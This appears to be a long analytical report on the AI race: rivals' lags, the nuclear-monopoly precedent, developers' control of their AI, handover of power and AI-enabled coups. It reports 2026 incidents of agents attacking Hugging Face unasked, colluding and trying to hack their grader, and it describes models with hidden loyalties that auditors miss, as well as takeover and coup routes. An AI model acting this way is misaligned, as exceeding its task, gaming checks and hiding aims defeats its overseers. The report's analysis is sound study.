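A straight line doesn't prove that AI isn't helping, however. The index's scale is arbitrary, so a point gained in 2026 may represent more progress than one gained in 2024. Improvements may also have become harder to find, with AI's help making up for the difficulty. But the models that Hong tried could not yet replace Epoch AI's employees.

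Hardware may limit the self-improvement loop even after AI systems can do AI research, because they would need chips both to run on and to run their experiments. Nobody knows what conditions such a loop needs or where it would stop. The premise that AI speeds up research is the easiest of the three to believe, but the argument depends on the size of the speedup, which is still a guess.

### How far behind the rivals are

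Every model to top Epoch AI's index from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months over that period, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. Newer comparisons often use open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to download and run. Most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects several measurements of how far these models lag. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, has also measured the lag, partly with test questions that developers cannot have trained on. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* gives a more recent figure for China's lag.

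| Models that trail | Abilities compared | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese, 2023 to 2025 | General | 7 months on average | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight, October 2025 | General | About 3 months | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight, January to May 2026 | General | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek V4, spring 2026 | Five fields, including hacking and mathematics | About 8 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.3 (open-weight), October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |
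| Best Chinese, late 2026 | Dozens of tests | About 6.5 months | 80,000 Hours |

The figures differ because the tests differ, but all are under a year. They also change with the news. In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat Anthropic's recent flagship, Opus 4.8, in one popular ranking. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that the American lead might have collapsed, but the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found the model significantly below the newest frontier models at hacking. By late November, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the Chinese lag could grow to nine months. A single impressive release or bad season is poor evidence that the lead has gone or become permanent.

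The lag is surprisingly short. According to 80,000 Hours, the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China. If quadrupling compute doubles the pace, as Gan assumes, American research should be about four times as fast, and the lead should widen every year. It hasn't, so the followers are probably getting a lot from the leaders. One way is distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Followers also learn from published research and buy or rent American chips. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) adds that developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing power, so a follower can reach a given level with less than the leader used.

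Theft could close the gap faster. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that, with current security, companies can't stop a determined state from stealing a model. The thief would still need chips to run it, and a lead in chips is harder to steal than a lead in software. If two countries had the same model, the one with 16 times as many chips could run 16 times as many copies. Miles Brundage, another contributor to the RAND volume, therefore expects other states to be close behind the United States but short of computing power.

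So far, no developer's lead has grown faster than rivals could copy its work, but that may change. A rival can't distil a model that it can't query, and Anthropic has stopped releasing its newest frontier models to the general public. A developer that keeps its best model private, secures it well and uses it for research might pull away from its rivals. Companies' safety measures could therefore make a single winner more likely.

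### From capability to power

Even a huge lead in AI might not let a country dominate a nuclear-armed rival. Fearon argues that the leading country would need either a first strike that destroyed all of its rival's nuclear weapons or an almost perfect defence against them. A first strike would have to find every submarine, mobile launcher and buried warhead at about the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right in an operation that nobody could rehearse, against an enemy using decoys. Even a perfect missile shield would leave other routes open, such as smuggling a bomb in by sea.

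North Korea shows how much protection nuclear weapons give. Its population is 7% of America's and its economy is tiny, yet the United States can't safely invade it. Fearon compares conflict before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. Conflict between nuclear states is more like an auction, where each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A weaker state can outbid a stronger one if it cares more about the outcome, as a government fighting for survival generally does.

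Production is another obstacle. An AI may have a brilliant idea for a drone swarm, but someone has to build the factories, supply them with power and parts, and train soldiers to use the drones. Suppose a new weapon takes 12 months to design and 18 months to put into production. If AI cuts the design time to a day, the total falls only from 30 months to about 18. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a similar view, drawn from the history of earlier technologies, that military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons.

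Software is the most likely exception because it doesn't require a new factory. Fearon accepts that an AI able to remove every weakness from its owner's computer systems while disabling the enemy's military communications could greatly strengthen a conventional attack, at least for a while. He doesn't know whether this is realistic. He also makes an exception for AI that could control people's minds, which he considers fanciful.

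His argument is weaker for AI far beyond human ability. Fearon doubts that it is useful to define something nobody can yet conceive of, and prefers to ask how physics, missing information and human organisation would limit it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* replies that a danger can be hard to imagine without being improbable. Both points are fair. Known limits are a good guide to what human-level AI could do in its first few years, but they become less reliable as AI finds methods that the people who listed the limits never considered.

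Deterrence also protects only some countries, and only from foreign attack. Nine states have nuclear weapons, which can't protect them from a power grab by their own officials or companies. A winner might therefore fall short of Bostrom's "complete" domination because it couldn't conquer China or Russia, but still dominate most of the world.

### Whether the race has a finish line

In the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, Sam Roggeveen quotes the technology analyst Dan Wang, who doubts that the AI race has a finish line. Wang thinks Chinese developers would follow closely if an American company built superintelligence. Unless the advantage was decisive immediately, the United States might fail to keep its monopoly, as it did with the atomic bomb. He would rather ask which country will make better use of AI over decades, and that depends on electricity, factories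 and workers as well as models.

The RAND volume does not use one definition of the race throughout. Its editors cite an article by Colin Kahl and Jim Mitre that describes five separate races between the United States and China. A country could win one of these and lose another.

Another Lowy Institute article takes the opposite view, putting the length of the winner's monopoly at "near infinity". That would follow if the first AI could prevent all later ones, but whether it could is the point in dispute.

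A better reply to Wang is that a short lead could be enough if progress became very fast. At 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, a seven-month lead is about 8 points. Suppose that research becomes ten times as fast (an invented figure) on the day a developer's AI takes it over, and that a rival reaches the same stage seven months later. By then the leader has gained 82 points, about three times the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, which came out nearly three years apart.

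In this example, the rival is still seven months behind, so a factory that takes 18 months to build would open 11 months after the rival reached the same stage. A short lead therefore becomes decisive only if the leader can quickly do something irreversible with it. The leader might lengthen its lead by hacking the rival's data centres to sabotage them. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that developers can't currently prevent well-resourced sabotage, so a frightened rival might attack the leader's data centres first.

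Nobody knows how far ahead of China the United States would have to be before it could slow down. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington this question. None of them had a clear answer.

Governments may act on where they believe the threshold is, even if they are wrong. In the RAND volume, Karl Mueller argues that leaders' beliefs about AI matter more for peace than what AI can do, because a state that thinks its rival is about to become unbeatable may attack while it still can. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* gives reasons to doubt that this would happen soon: politicians tend to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and the leading AI powers both have nuclear weapons. But the risk of nuclear war may not deter an attack, since the United States accepted that risk over Soviet missiles in Cuba.

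### The American nuclear monopoly

The American monopoly on atomic weapons is the closest precedent for the winner of an AI race deciding what to do with its lead. It lasted just over four years, from the first US test on 16 July 1945 to the first Soviet test on 29 August 1949.

The Americans used the bomb within a month of first testing it, destroying Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945 and killing at least 110,000 people, most of them civilians. Japan surrendered within days, although historians still argue about how much the bombs contributed.

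After that, the American nuclear monopoly was weaker than it looked. The United States had only nine bombs in the middle of 1946, 13 a year later and about 50 in 1948. The Soviet Union had just survived a war that killed some 27 million of its people, and its army held half of Europe. A few dozen bombs might have devastated Soviet cities without stopping that army. It is therefore doubtful that the Americans had a decisive strategic advantage, at least until the last year or so of the monopoly.

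In June 1946 the United States offered to give up the bomb. Under its proposal, the Baruch Plan, an international authority would have controlled dangerous atomic work everywhere, starting with uranium mining, and no country could have vetoed punishment for violations. The United States would have surrendered its weapons only once the controls were working, but the Soviet Union wanted it to destroy them first. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* attributes the plan's failure to Stalin's realisation that America's allies could easily outvote his own. The plan seemed generous to the Americans, but the Soviet Union saw it as a way to make the American lead permanent. Congress meanwhile cut off nuclear cooperation even with Britain, which had helped to build the bomb.

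Some people wanted America to use its atomic monopoly before it ended. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, wrote in 1946 that a ruthlessly realistic America would destroy any unfriendly country's ability to make atomic weapons. The philosopher Bertrand Russell favoured threatening the Soviet Union with war if it refused international control. President Truman didn't start such a war. The monopoly didn't deter Stalin from blockading West Berlin in 1948, and Truman responded by moving bombers to Britain but supplying the city by air.

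Copying ended the American nuclear monopoly sooner than the United States expected. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the American project, passed details of the Nagasaki bomb to Soviet intelligence, and the first Soviet bomb closely followed that design. The Soviet Union also needed uranium and the plants to process it. In the summer of 1949, American intelligence still thought the most likely date for a Soviet bomb was 1953.

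The case supports Wang's doubts about lasting leads. It is also some evidence that a winner may hold back, but it is one case, and it is unclear how much of the restraint came from conscience and how much from a shortage of bombs. Roggeveen adds that being first mattered enormously in the Second World War, when the combatants were fighting for survival, but that being second or third seems to have mattered much less in the Cold War.

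In some ways a winner in AI would be in a weaker position than Truman was in 1945. Its initial lead would probably be months instead of years, and its main rivals would already have nuclear weapons, whereas the Soviet Union had none. In other ways it would be stronger. A capable AI might design a better AI, which no bomb could do. Atomic bombs also work only by mass destruction, and the horror of that was a reason not to use them. A leader that could disable its rival's defences without killing anyone would find it harder to hold back.

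Finally, an atomic bomb has no aims of its own. According to Dialogue Review, Bostrom argues that much of what stops people from exploiting a decisive advantage would not stop an AI. For example, most people would refuse to bet everything they own on an even chance of doubling it, but an AI might accept. Truman's restraint is no evidence of what an AI would do if its developers lost control of it.

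### Several winners, or a government

The race could also end without a single winner. Progress might stall, leaving the leading developers as ordinary large companies whose owners' character would matter about as much as it does in other industries. Or several developers might reach advanced AI at nearly the same time. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three American frontier companies with a changing group of dozens in China. Mateusz thinks that steady, roughly equal progress on both sides could lead to a stand-off like the Cold War, with proxy wars.

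With several winners, one developer's good character does less to keep everyone safe. If a single winner had a 5% chance of using its AI destructively, replacing it with a perfectly trustworthy developer would remove the whole risk. With five winners, each with an independent 5% chance, the probability that at least one does so is 23%, and making one of them perfectly trustworthy lowers it only to 19%. One very bad developer matters much more. If one of the five has a 50% chance, the probability rises to 59%.

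These invented figures assume that nobody can stop an attack. If the other developers could block four attacks out of five, the total risk from the original five would fall from 23% to about 5%, the same as with a single winner. Whether several winners are safer than one therefore depends heavily on how well they can block each other's attacks.

The evidence on whether AI favours defenders is mixed. Fearon expects it to favour them in most conventional battles, but he worries more about individuals and small groups that might use it to make biological weapons. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the open-weight GLM-5.3 could turn newly published Firefox security fixes into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes. The model was months behind the frontier, and anyone could download it, so its developer's intentions offered little protection.

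Governments might instead take over the leading companies. In 2024 a US congressional commission recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort that produced the first atomic bombs, to build AGI. Under such a programme, the character of company founders would matter less than the government's aims and the courts, legislators and officials who could restrain it.

The Manhattan Project suggests that the people who build advanced AI may not keep a say in how it is used. In July 1945 Leo Szilard and dozens of other project scientists petitioned Truman not to use the bomb on Japan unless it had refused publicly stated terms of surrender. The petition did not reach Truman before the bombing. AI developers might have more influence than the physicists did, because they can train a model to refuse certain orders before they hand it over, but that influence would last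 only until the new owners retrained the model.

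## Competence: whether the winner could control its AI

Everything a winner might do with its lead depends on its AI doing what the winner wants. Competence is the ability to ensure this, and it is separate from good intentions. A winner could have both, only competence, only good intentions, or neither.

| | The winner keeps control | The winner loses control |
|---|---|---|
| The winner means well | Beneficial use is likely, although the winner may impose its own idea of a good world | The AI pursues its own aims |
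| The winner means harm | Destructive use | The AI pursues its own aims |

The entries on the right are the same because the outcome there depends on the AI's aims and no longer on its owner's. The less likely a developer is to keep control of its AI, the less its intentions matter. Suppose a decent developer would use its AI well 90% of the time and a bad one 10% of the time. If each has an 80% chance of keeping control, replacing the bad developer with the decent one raises the chance of a good outcome from 8% to 72%. If each has only a 5% chance, the increase is from 0.5% to 4.5%. These figures are invented, and the calculation treats every loss of control as a bad outcome.

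Good intentions are no use once the AI has stopped obeying, but they can help indirectly before then, because a developer that cares about other people has more reason to pay for safety work.

### The view that nobody would win

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that no developer could keep control of a superintelligence built with current methods. Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in California, and Soares is its president. They expect such an AI to kill everyone, no matter who built it.

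The argument starts from how developers make AI. They don't write a model's aims into it, but train it by adjusting billions of numbers until it behaves well, and no one can yet read its aims from those numbers. Good behaviour in training is a poor guide to those aims, because many different aims can produce the same behaviour until circumstances change. Humans evolved a taste for sweetness, which led them to energy-rich fruit, but they later invented sweeteners with almost no energy. A superintelligence with similarly unexpected aims would probably seek resources that people need, and it would be able to take them.

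They think testing can't remove the danger, because developers can safely experiment only on AI that is too weak to overpower them. The developers' methods must then work the first time on AI that is strong enough to do so. Engineers usually learn from their failures, but they couldn't learn from this one because nobody would survive it.

The comparison with evolution is the easiest part of the argument to challenge. Developers can examine a model partway through training and retrain it if they find a fault, which had no equivalent in the evolution of brains. But a capable AI might hide its faults. The conclusion also depends on methods staying roughly as they are, so someone who expects much better ones in time can accept the argument and still expect the winner to control its AI. Still, anyone who gives the argument a 50% chance of being right can't put the winner's chance of controlling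 a superintelligence above 50%.

### How a race weakens control

A race can lower competence most directly by leaving less time for testing. The same amount of testing time also accomplishes less when models improve faster. METR worked with Anthropic's internal data and staff for 11 weeks before publishing its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. At that speed, the next model improves as much during a ten-week safety review as it once would have in about 20 weeks.

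The estimate is rough. METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 and attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI in research, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The measure relies on tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement. The estimate also seems to conflict with the straight line on Epoch AI's index. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz offers an explanation in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI). He writes that Anthropic's public models alone could fit a steady rate with one jump, but that the acceleration is plain once the data include its unreleased models.

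A race may also favor reckless developers. Suppose two equally skilled developers are building the same AI. One needs 24 months and has a 90% chance of controlling the result. The other skips precautions, needs 18 months and has a 50% chance. On these invented figures, the careless developer wins, so the winner has a 50% chance of controlling its AI, even though the average for the two developers is 70%. Honest mistakes can have the same effect. Developers that underestimate the danger will spend the least time on precautions and tend to finish first, just as the highest bidder for an oil field is often the one who most overestimated the oil.

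Skill can outweigh this selection for recklessness. In the 2013 model's two-team race, the winner was more careful than the loser because its head start allowed it to be. The selection should be strongest when developers are about equally capable, as the leaders are in late 2026.

When AI does its developer's research, people must check work they may not fully understand. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the company is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI, though its researchers told METR that they still used the models mainly as assistants.

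The models' help is uneven, too. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. AI has improved fastest at work that a computer can check, such as coding and mathematics. But much of safety research depends on judgement, so AI may speed up the development of dangerous systems more than research on how to control them.

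A developer in a hurry will be tempted to trust the AI's safety work anyway. *Types of Handoff to AIs*, a draft posted for comment, distinguishes handing over trust from handing over decisions. Managers who approve every new model themselves have still handed over trust if they rely on an AI's assurance that the model is safe.

### What a leader can do with its lead

Being ahead also helps a developer control its AI. It has revenue to pay safety researchers, computing power for their experiments, and the newest models to study before anyone else. In his September essay, Amodei called current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into what makes AI go well or badly. On this view, a company at the frontier can find faults that an equally careful company with less money and older models would miss.

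The blogger Scott Alexander defends a strategy that depends on this advantage, which he calls Plan C. Careful companies would build dangerous AI as early as possible, spend their lead making it safe, and release it just before less careful rivals caught up. Zvi explains in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* that Alexander would prefer a global pause but thinks it probably won't happen. SURA stands for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness", the policy of resigning from AI companies and warning the public. Alexander fears that this policy would ruin Plan C's chances by removing people who worry about alignment from the companies that most need them.

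Vitalik Buterin (2026), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, objects in *Contra Scott on SURA* that Plan C sounds wiser than openly domineering plans to win the race but amounts to the same thing. He says that under both, people who think they are the good guys are supposed to speed up. He holds his view with only medium confidence and thinks anyone more certain about where AI is going is "totally crazy".

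Plan C needs a long enough lead. If a rival's pace doubles, a three-month lead lasts about six weeks. Anthropic and OpenAI are level on Epoch AI's index, so neither has a lead over the other to use. The companies with the most resources for safety work may therefore have little time to use them unless they slow down together.

### What went wrong in 2026

In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability, though nobody had asked them to. Amodei describes a swarm that went after targets unrelated to its task, with agents sacrificing themselves for the group and trying to hack the system that graded them. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) found that about 1,200 had been exchanging messages and about 700 joined the attack.

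OpenAI was slow to realise what had happened. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on the 16th. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI found only on the 20th that its own agents were probably responsible.

This was a limited loss of control, because OpenAI could still contain the agents once it had identified them. The failure was partly technical, since the agents pursued aims that OpenAI hadn't given them, and partly organisational, since the barriers between them failed and nobody noticed in time. METR thought the agents' main aim was to understand how the test was scored. Training for high scores might produce such an aim, which fits Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that developers end up with AIs whose aims they didn't choose. This is much weaker evidence that developers won't be able to correct those aims.

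Other developers have had similar, less severe incidents. Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The incidents dated back to April. Anthropic has a reputation for caution but still set up the tests wrongly, and competence depends on routine work such as configuring tests as well as on research.

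These attacks did little economic damage. Amodei fears that luck and weak models explain much of that. In September he worried that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm with the same degree of misalignment might be able to take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He was arguing for a slowdown at the time, and his forecast assumes that capabilities grow while safeguards don't. OpenAI has since paused some of its training to improve its security, so that assumption may be too pessimistic, though nobody outside the company has confirmed how much safer its systems are.

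### How developers rate their own risk

Developers publish ratings of their models' dangers in risk reports and in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. Many of these ratings describe what a model *could* do, such as OpenAI's "Critical" level of hacking, which the company thought Astra might reach. Competence depends instead on whether a model would do such things against its developer's wishes.

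Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 comes closer to that question in its section on AI that automates AI research. Anthropic rated the catastrophic risk from the models it had on 15 July as low. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read her colleagues' assessment of the company, and it looked to her as if Anthropic had crossed the threshold that its policy calls "dramatic acceleration".

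A low rating for July's models may not apply to November's. Claude Fable 5.2 came out after METR had finished its work at Anthropic. Checking ratings takes months, and models are improving so quickly that the ratings will always lag behind.

Anthropic gave METR much more access than outsiders usually get, showing it results from unreleased models and information about training and computing power, and letting it interview staff. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so the public saw much less. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. In a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that revealing what drove the speed-up would give other developers "a roadmap".

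McCandlish's reason is plausible, and it also points to a drawback of racing, since a company without rivals could show its evidence to everyone. METR could at least publish its main conclusions and say which ones relied on redacted material. It also admitted that its researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to interpret much of what they saw.

Zvi finds that risk reports from Anthropic and OpenAI often contain things that are alarming or embarrassing for the companies, which suggests that the reports aren't merely advertising. But he can't see how a law could require a report that a reluctant developer would find hard to game. Self-ratings are therefore most useful when they contain bad news, and a reassuring one is only about as reliable as the outside check behind it.

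### Whether careful work is enough

In his November essay, Amodei argues that the danger of losing control of AI depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what is happening inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He believes developers can make the risks very small with the right choices, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it couldn't build AI safely.

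Mowshowitz calls this "the operational excellence theory of alignment" and complains that Amodei asserts it without arguing for it. He accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's models. But in his view, Amodei doesn't explain why he thinks Anthropic can build far more powerful AI safely, or why the company would find out in time if it couldn't. The second omission is serious because a company can't reliably keep a promise to stop if it can't tell when it should.

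Some of Anthropic's staff are less confident than Amodei, its chief executive. When the engineer Jacob Coxon resigned in September, he accused Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right about the danger. In a post quoted in Newport's *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, he put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. Hubinger wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was not clearly on track to do so. The 10% figure is a personal estimate, but his statement about the plan is stronger evidence because he would be among the first to know if Anthropic had one. Amodei could still be right that good choices would make the risks very small, but his company hasn't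 yet worked out what those choices are.

Control depends largely on whether AI will keep failing in small, visible ways before it can fail catastrophically. If it does, developers can learn from each failure, and careful work may be enough. If AI behaves well until it is strong enough to resist correction, success with weaker models will be poor preparation. The incidents of 2026 were visible and correctable, which is encouraging, but Yudkowsky and Soares would also expect such failures from models too weak to get away with anything worse.

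### Handing over power on purpose

A developer might succeed in aligning its AI and then deliberately give it power. The developer's intentions would still matter when it chose the AI's values beforehand, but only then. Afterward, people would depend on the AI's aims, much as they would if the developer had lost control of it by accident.

In the autumn of 2026, people in the industry began to argue openly about whether this was where their plans led. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, claimed in a Harvard lecture that the industry had largely accepted a future in which AI takes increasing control of companies and governing bodies. He later adapted the lecture as an essay, *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026). Ball, who wants people to reject this future, said they expect it because they think it is inevitable, not because they agree it is good (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive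 Dean Ball Rejects "Silent Consensus" That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026).

In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) reports that an employee of a large AI company told her that rule by a hopefully benevolent AI was not his preferred outcome, but that he could see no other once superintelligence existed. He feared that outcome less than everyone dying. One anonymous remark can't show how common this attitude is, though Teslo says she often heard similar views in her first three weeks in San Francisco.

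Some people favour handing control to an AI. Alexander, whom Teslo quotes, would rather let a godlike AI choose a direction for itself and humanity, provided people were satisfied that it was fully aligned. Supporters compare this to self-driving cars, arguing that people should drive less if the cars prove safer than human drivers, and that if an AI proves better at preventing disasters, refusing to let it do so may be unethical. Teslo doubts that anyone could establish that an AI was that benevolent, and asks when most of humanity would have consented. The comparison is also weak because a city can ban self-driving cars if they start to crash, but people may have no way to remove an AI that governs them.

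In November, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) cited unnamed sources who said that some Anthropic employees had reached a consensus in favour of safely handing authority to superintelligent systems. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reported that Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He argued that the case against autocracy applies equally to government by AI, even if an AI would decide faster or better. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Zvi found this consistent with Amodei's earlier public statements and suspected that the criticism came largely from OpenAI. Mills's report is therefore better evidence of a quarrel between rivals than of Anthropic's plans.

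Amodei accepts that AI will do more work without supervision, such as driving cars and designing drugs, but he wants limits when that work is building AI. Anthropic doesn't expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models without meaningful human supervision, and Amodei warns that people may not be able to trust alignment research done by AI.

A handover could also happen without anyone choosing it. If one company lets its AI make purchasing and research decisions in minutes while a rival waits a day for a manager's approval, the rival could lose business until it stops requiring approval too. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon, quoted by Mowshowitz, observed that organisations end up giving more and more of themselves to AI, whatever their original goals.

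Taking decisions back might then be difficult. *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* argues that people's skills would decay without anyone noticing, because reviewers can go on sounding competent long after they have lost the ability to do the work. If the AI performed well, the loss would be even harder to see. To keep their skills, people would have to go on practising when it seemed most wasteful, and it is hard to imagine a company in a race doing that.

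Opponents of a handover have proposed few alternatives in any detail. In *AI #197*, Zvi Mowshowitz objects that "'Handover is not the plan' is not a plan." OpenAI wants to limit how far AI can surpass people. The computer scientist Boaz Barak proposes using aligned AI to monitor other AI and stay ahead of any that is misaligned. Mowshowitz notes that this would require a cap on the rate of progress, and Barak doesn't know a good way to set one. Mowshowitz also opposes a handover, but he thinks every known way to avoid one after building superintelligence is either worse or unstable. The only better plan he knows of is not to build superintelligence.

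## Intentions: what those in control would do with it

If the winner keeps control of its AI, the outcome depends on what the people in charge want. It isn't always obvious who they are. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. The directors had the legal power to do this and answered to a nonprofit mission instead of shareholders. But more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, its largest investor, and Altman was back within five days. Three of the four directors who had dismissed him then left the board.

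The board had formal authority to act on its intentions, but the employees and the investor had more influence on the outcome. A government could overrule all of them by taking over the company or giving it orders. Instructions trained into the model matter too, at least until someone retrains it.

The balance of power among these groups may shift as AI improves. OpenAI's employees won in 2023 because the company was worth little without them. A company whose AI did most of the research could let its employees go.

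### Hard cases

Curing malaria is clearly a good use of AI and building a police state a destructive one. Some plausible plans are harder to classify. Much depends on whether people can still correct mistakes and whether the winner permanently excludes anyone.

A winner might disable all its rivals' data centres, without killing anyone, because it believes one rival is about to lose control of a dangerous AI. If it is right, it may have saved everyone. The emergency could justify acting without the rivals' consent, but not keeping control over them afterwards. If the winner shows its evidence to an international body, lets its rivals rebuild under common safety rules and obeys those rules itself, people can still correct a mistake. If it instead bars everyone else from ever building advanced AI, the exclusion is permanent, however sincere its fear was. Sincerity is also a poor safeguard because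 a developer that deeply distrusts its rivals will often see emergencies where there are none.

Another winner might share its wealth but keep all the power. If it paid everyone on Earth $50,000 a year (an invented figure), most people would be much richer than they are now, but they would have no say in how the winner used its AI and no recourse if it halved the payments. Amodei worries that democracy depends on the economy needing ordinary people, and that its social contract may fail once they lose that leverage. thezvi, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, expects the leverage to disappear and doubts that any distribution of wealth could prevent it. Anthropic's co-founders have generously pledged to donate 80% of their wealth, but the recipients would get no vote on what the company's AI does.

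Ending poverty is beneficial, and permanently shutting people out of decisions is destructive. A winner could do the first without the second.

Permanently fixing today's values is harder to condemn if most people share them, but the majority may be wrong. A winner might poll the whole world and train its AI to enforce the majority's morals forever. A similar poll in 1800 of the people with political rights would probably have kept women from voting and might have preserved slavery. Leaving values open is also risky because later generations may choose worse ones. Countries write some rights into constitutions for that reason, but people can usually amend them. A winner could protect free speech and elections, which let people change their minds, without fixing the conclusions they reach.

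Concentrated power is therefore not enough to make an outcome destructive. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that anyone who predicts a catastrophe from concentrated power should explain how that power becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail. In the past, one of the most important means of correction was for people to stop cooperating with those in power.

### Why rulers have needed other people

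More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, according to Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. In the podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (AXRP, 2025), Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* to explain how soldiers seize a country. Most soldiers don't want to fight their own side and want to be with the winners, so the plotters' main task is to convince each soldier that the others have already joined.

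That is why coup plotters seize radio stations. They announce that the generals support them, and if nobody contradicts the announcement, it seems true. A tenth of an army can succeed this way even if most of the other soldiers would prefer the old government, because those soldiers don't know how many others agree with them.

A ruler who seizes power still needs people to run the country. Davidson describes a military government in Ghana that became so unpopular that it handed power back. In stable democracies, soldiers expect one another to obey the constitution, so military coups are very rare. Elected leaders sometimes remove the checks on their power gradually, as in Venezuela. They still need officials and police officers who will carry out their orders, and a cause those people can believe in.

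Advanced AI could remove a ruler's need for other people's cooperation. If robots can replace soldiers and AI can replace civil servants, a ruler no longer has to worry that they will refuse an order. Strikes lose their force when machines can do the strikers' work. A ruler who took power in a coup could even replace the allies who helped, and so would not have to keep them happy.

Tax revenue from AI could have a similar effect. Governments that rely on oil revenue often become less accountable because they depend less on taxpayers. Forethought expects the same problem if a government can raise most of its revenue by taxing a few AI companies.

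An automated army also creates a new danger from outside the chain of command. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that hacking an army that runs on AI could give an attacker control of its weapons, whereas bombing it would destroy them.

### Three routes to a power grab

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways a small group could use AI to take over a country. All three require AI far more capable than the models of April 2025, when they published their report.

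#### AI workers loyal to one leader

A head of state could openly insist that the government's AI obey him. In one of the report's scenarios, tension with a foreign power is rising and the army is hurrying to buy robot soldiers. The president argues that they should follow his orders because he is commander-in-chief. The developers train the robots to obey both the law and the president, but give no clear guidance for when the two conflict. As a result, the robots will carry out illegal orders in some situations.

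Davidson thinks this could be enough for a coup without any brilliant strategy. He believes a robot army loyal to the president would violate the spirit of the American constitution, but he isn't confident that courts would find it illegal, because the people who wrote the constitution never considered robots.

#### Hidden loyalties

The head of an AI company has less formal authority than a president but more opportunity to tamper with the AI. Once AI did most of the company's research, he could order it to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation would build the same loyalty into its successors, and eventually the army might buy one of them.

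Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* describes a range of hidden loyalties, from a model that performs one fixed action when it meets a trigger to one that continually judges how best to help its secret master. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, by Kwon and colleagues, reports that researchers can already train open-weight models to have hidden loyalties that auditors do not detect when they can only question the model. It also cites a publicly deployed frontier model that systematically consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. This gave one person's opinions a weight that most users would not have expected, though it is far less serious than a coup.

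#### Exclusive access

A few people might keep the best AI for themselves and use it to plan a takeover, hack the army's systems or design new weapons. An executive who controlled enough automated factories could secretly build an army. Today, such a project would need thousands of workers, any of whom might report it.

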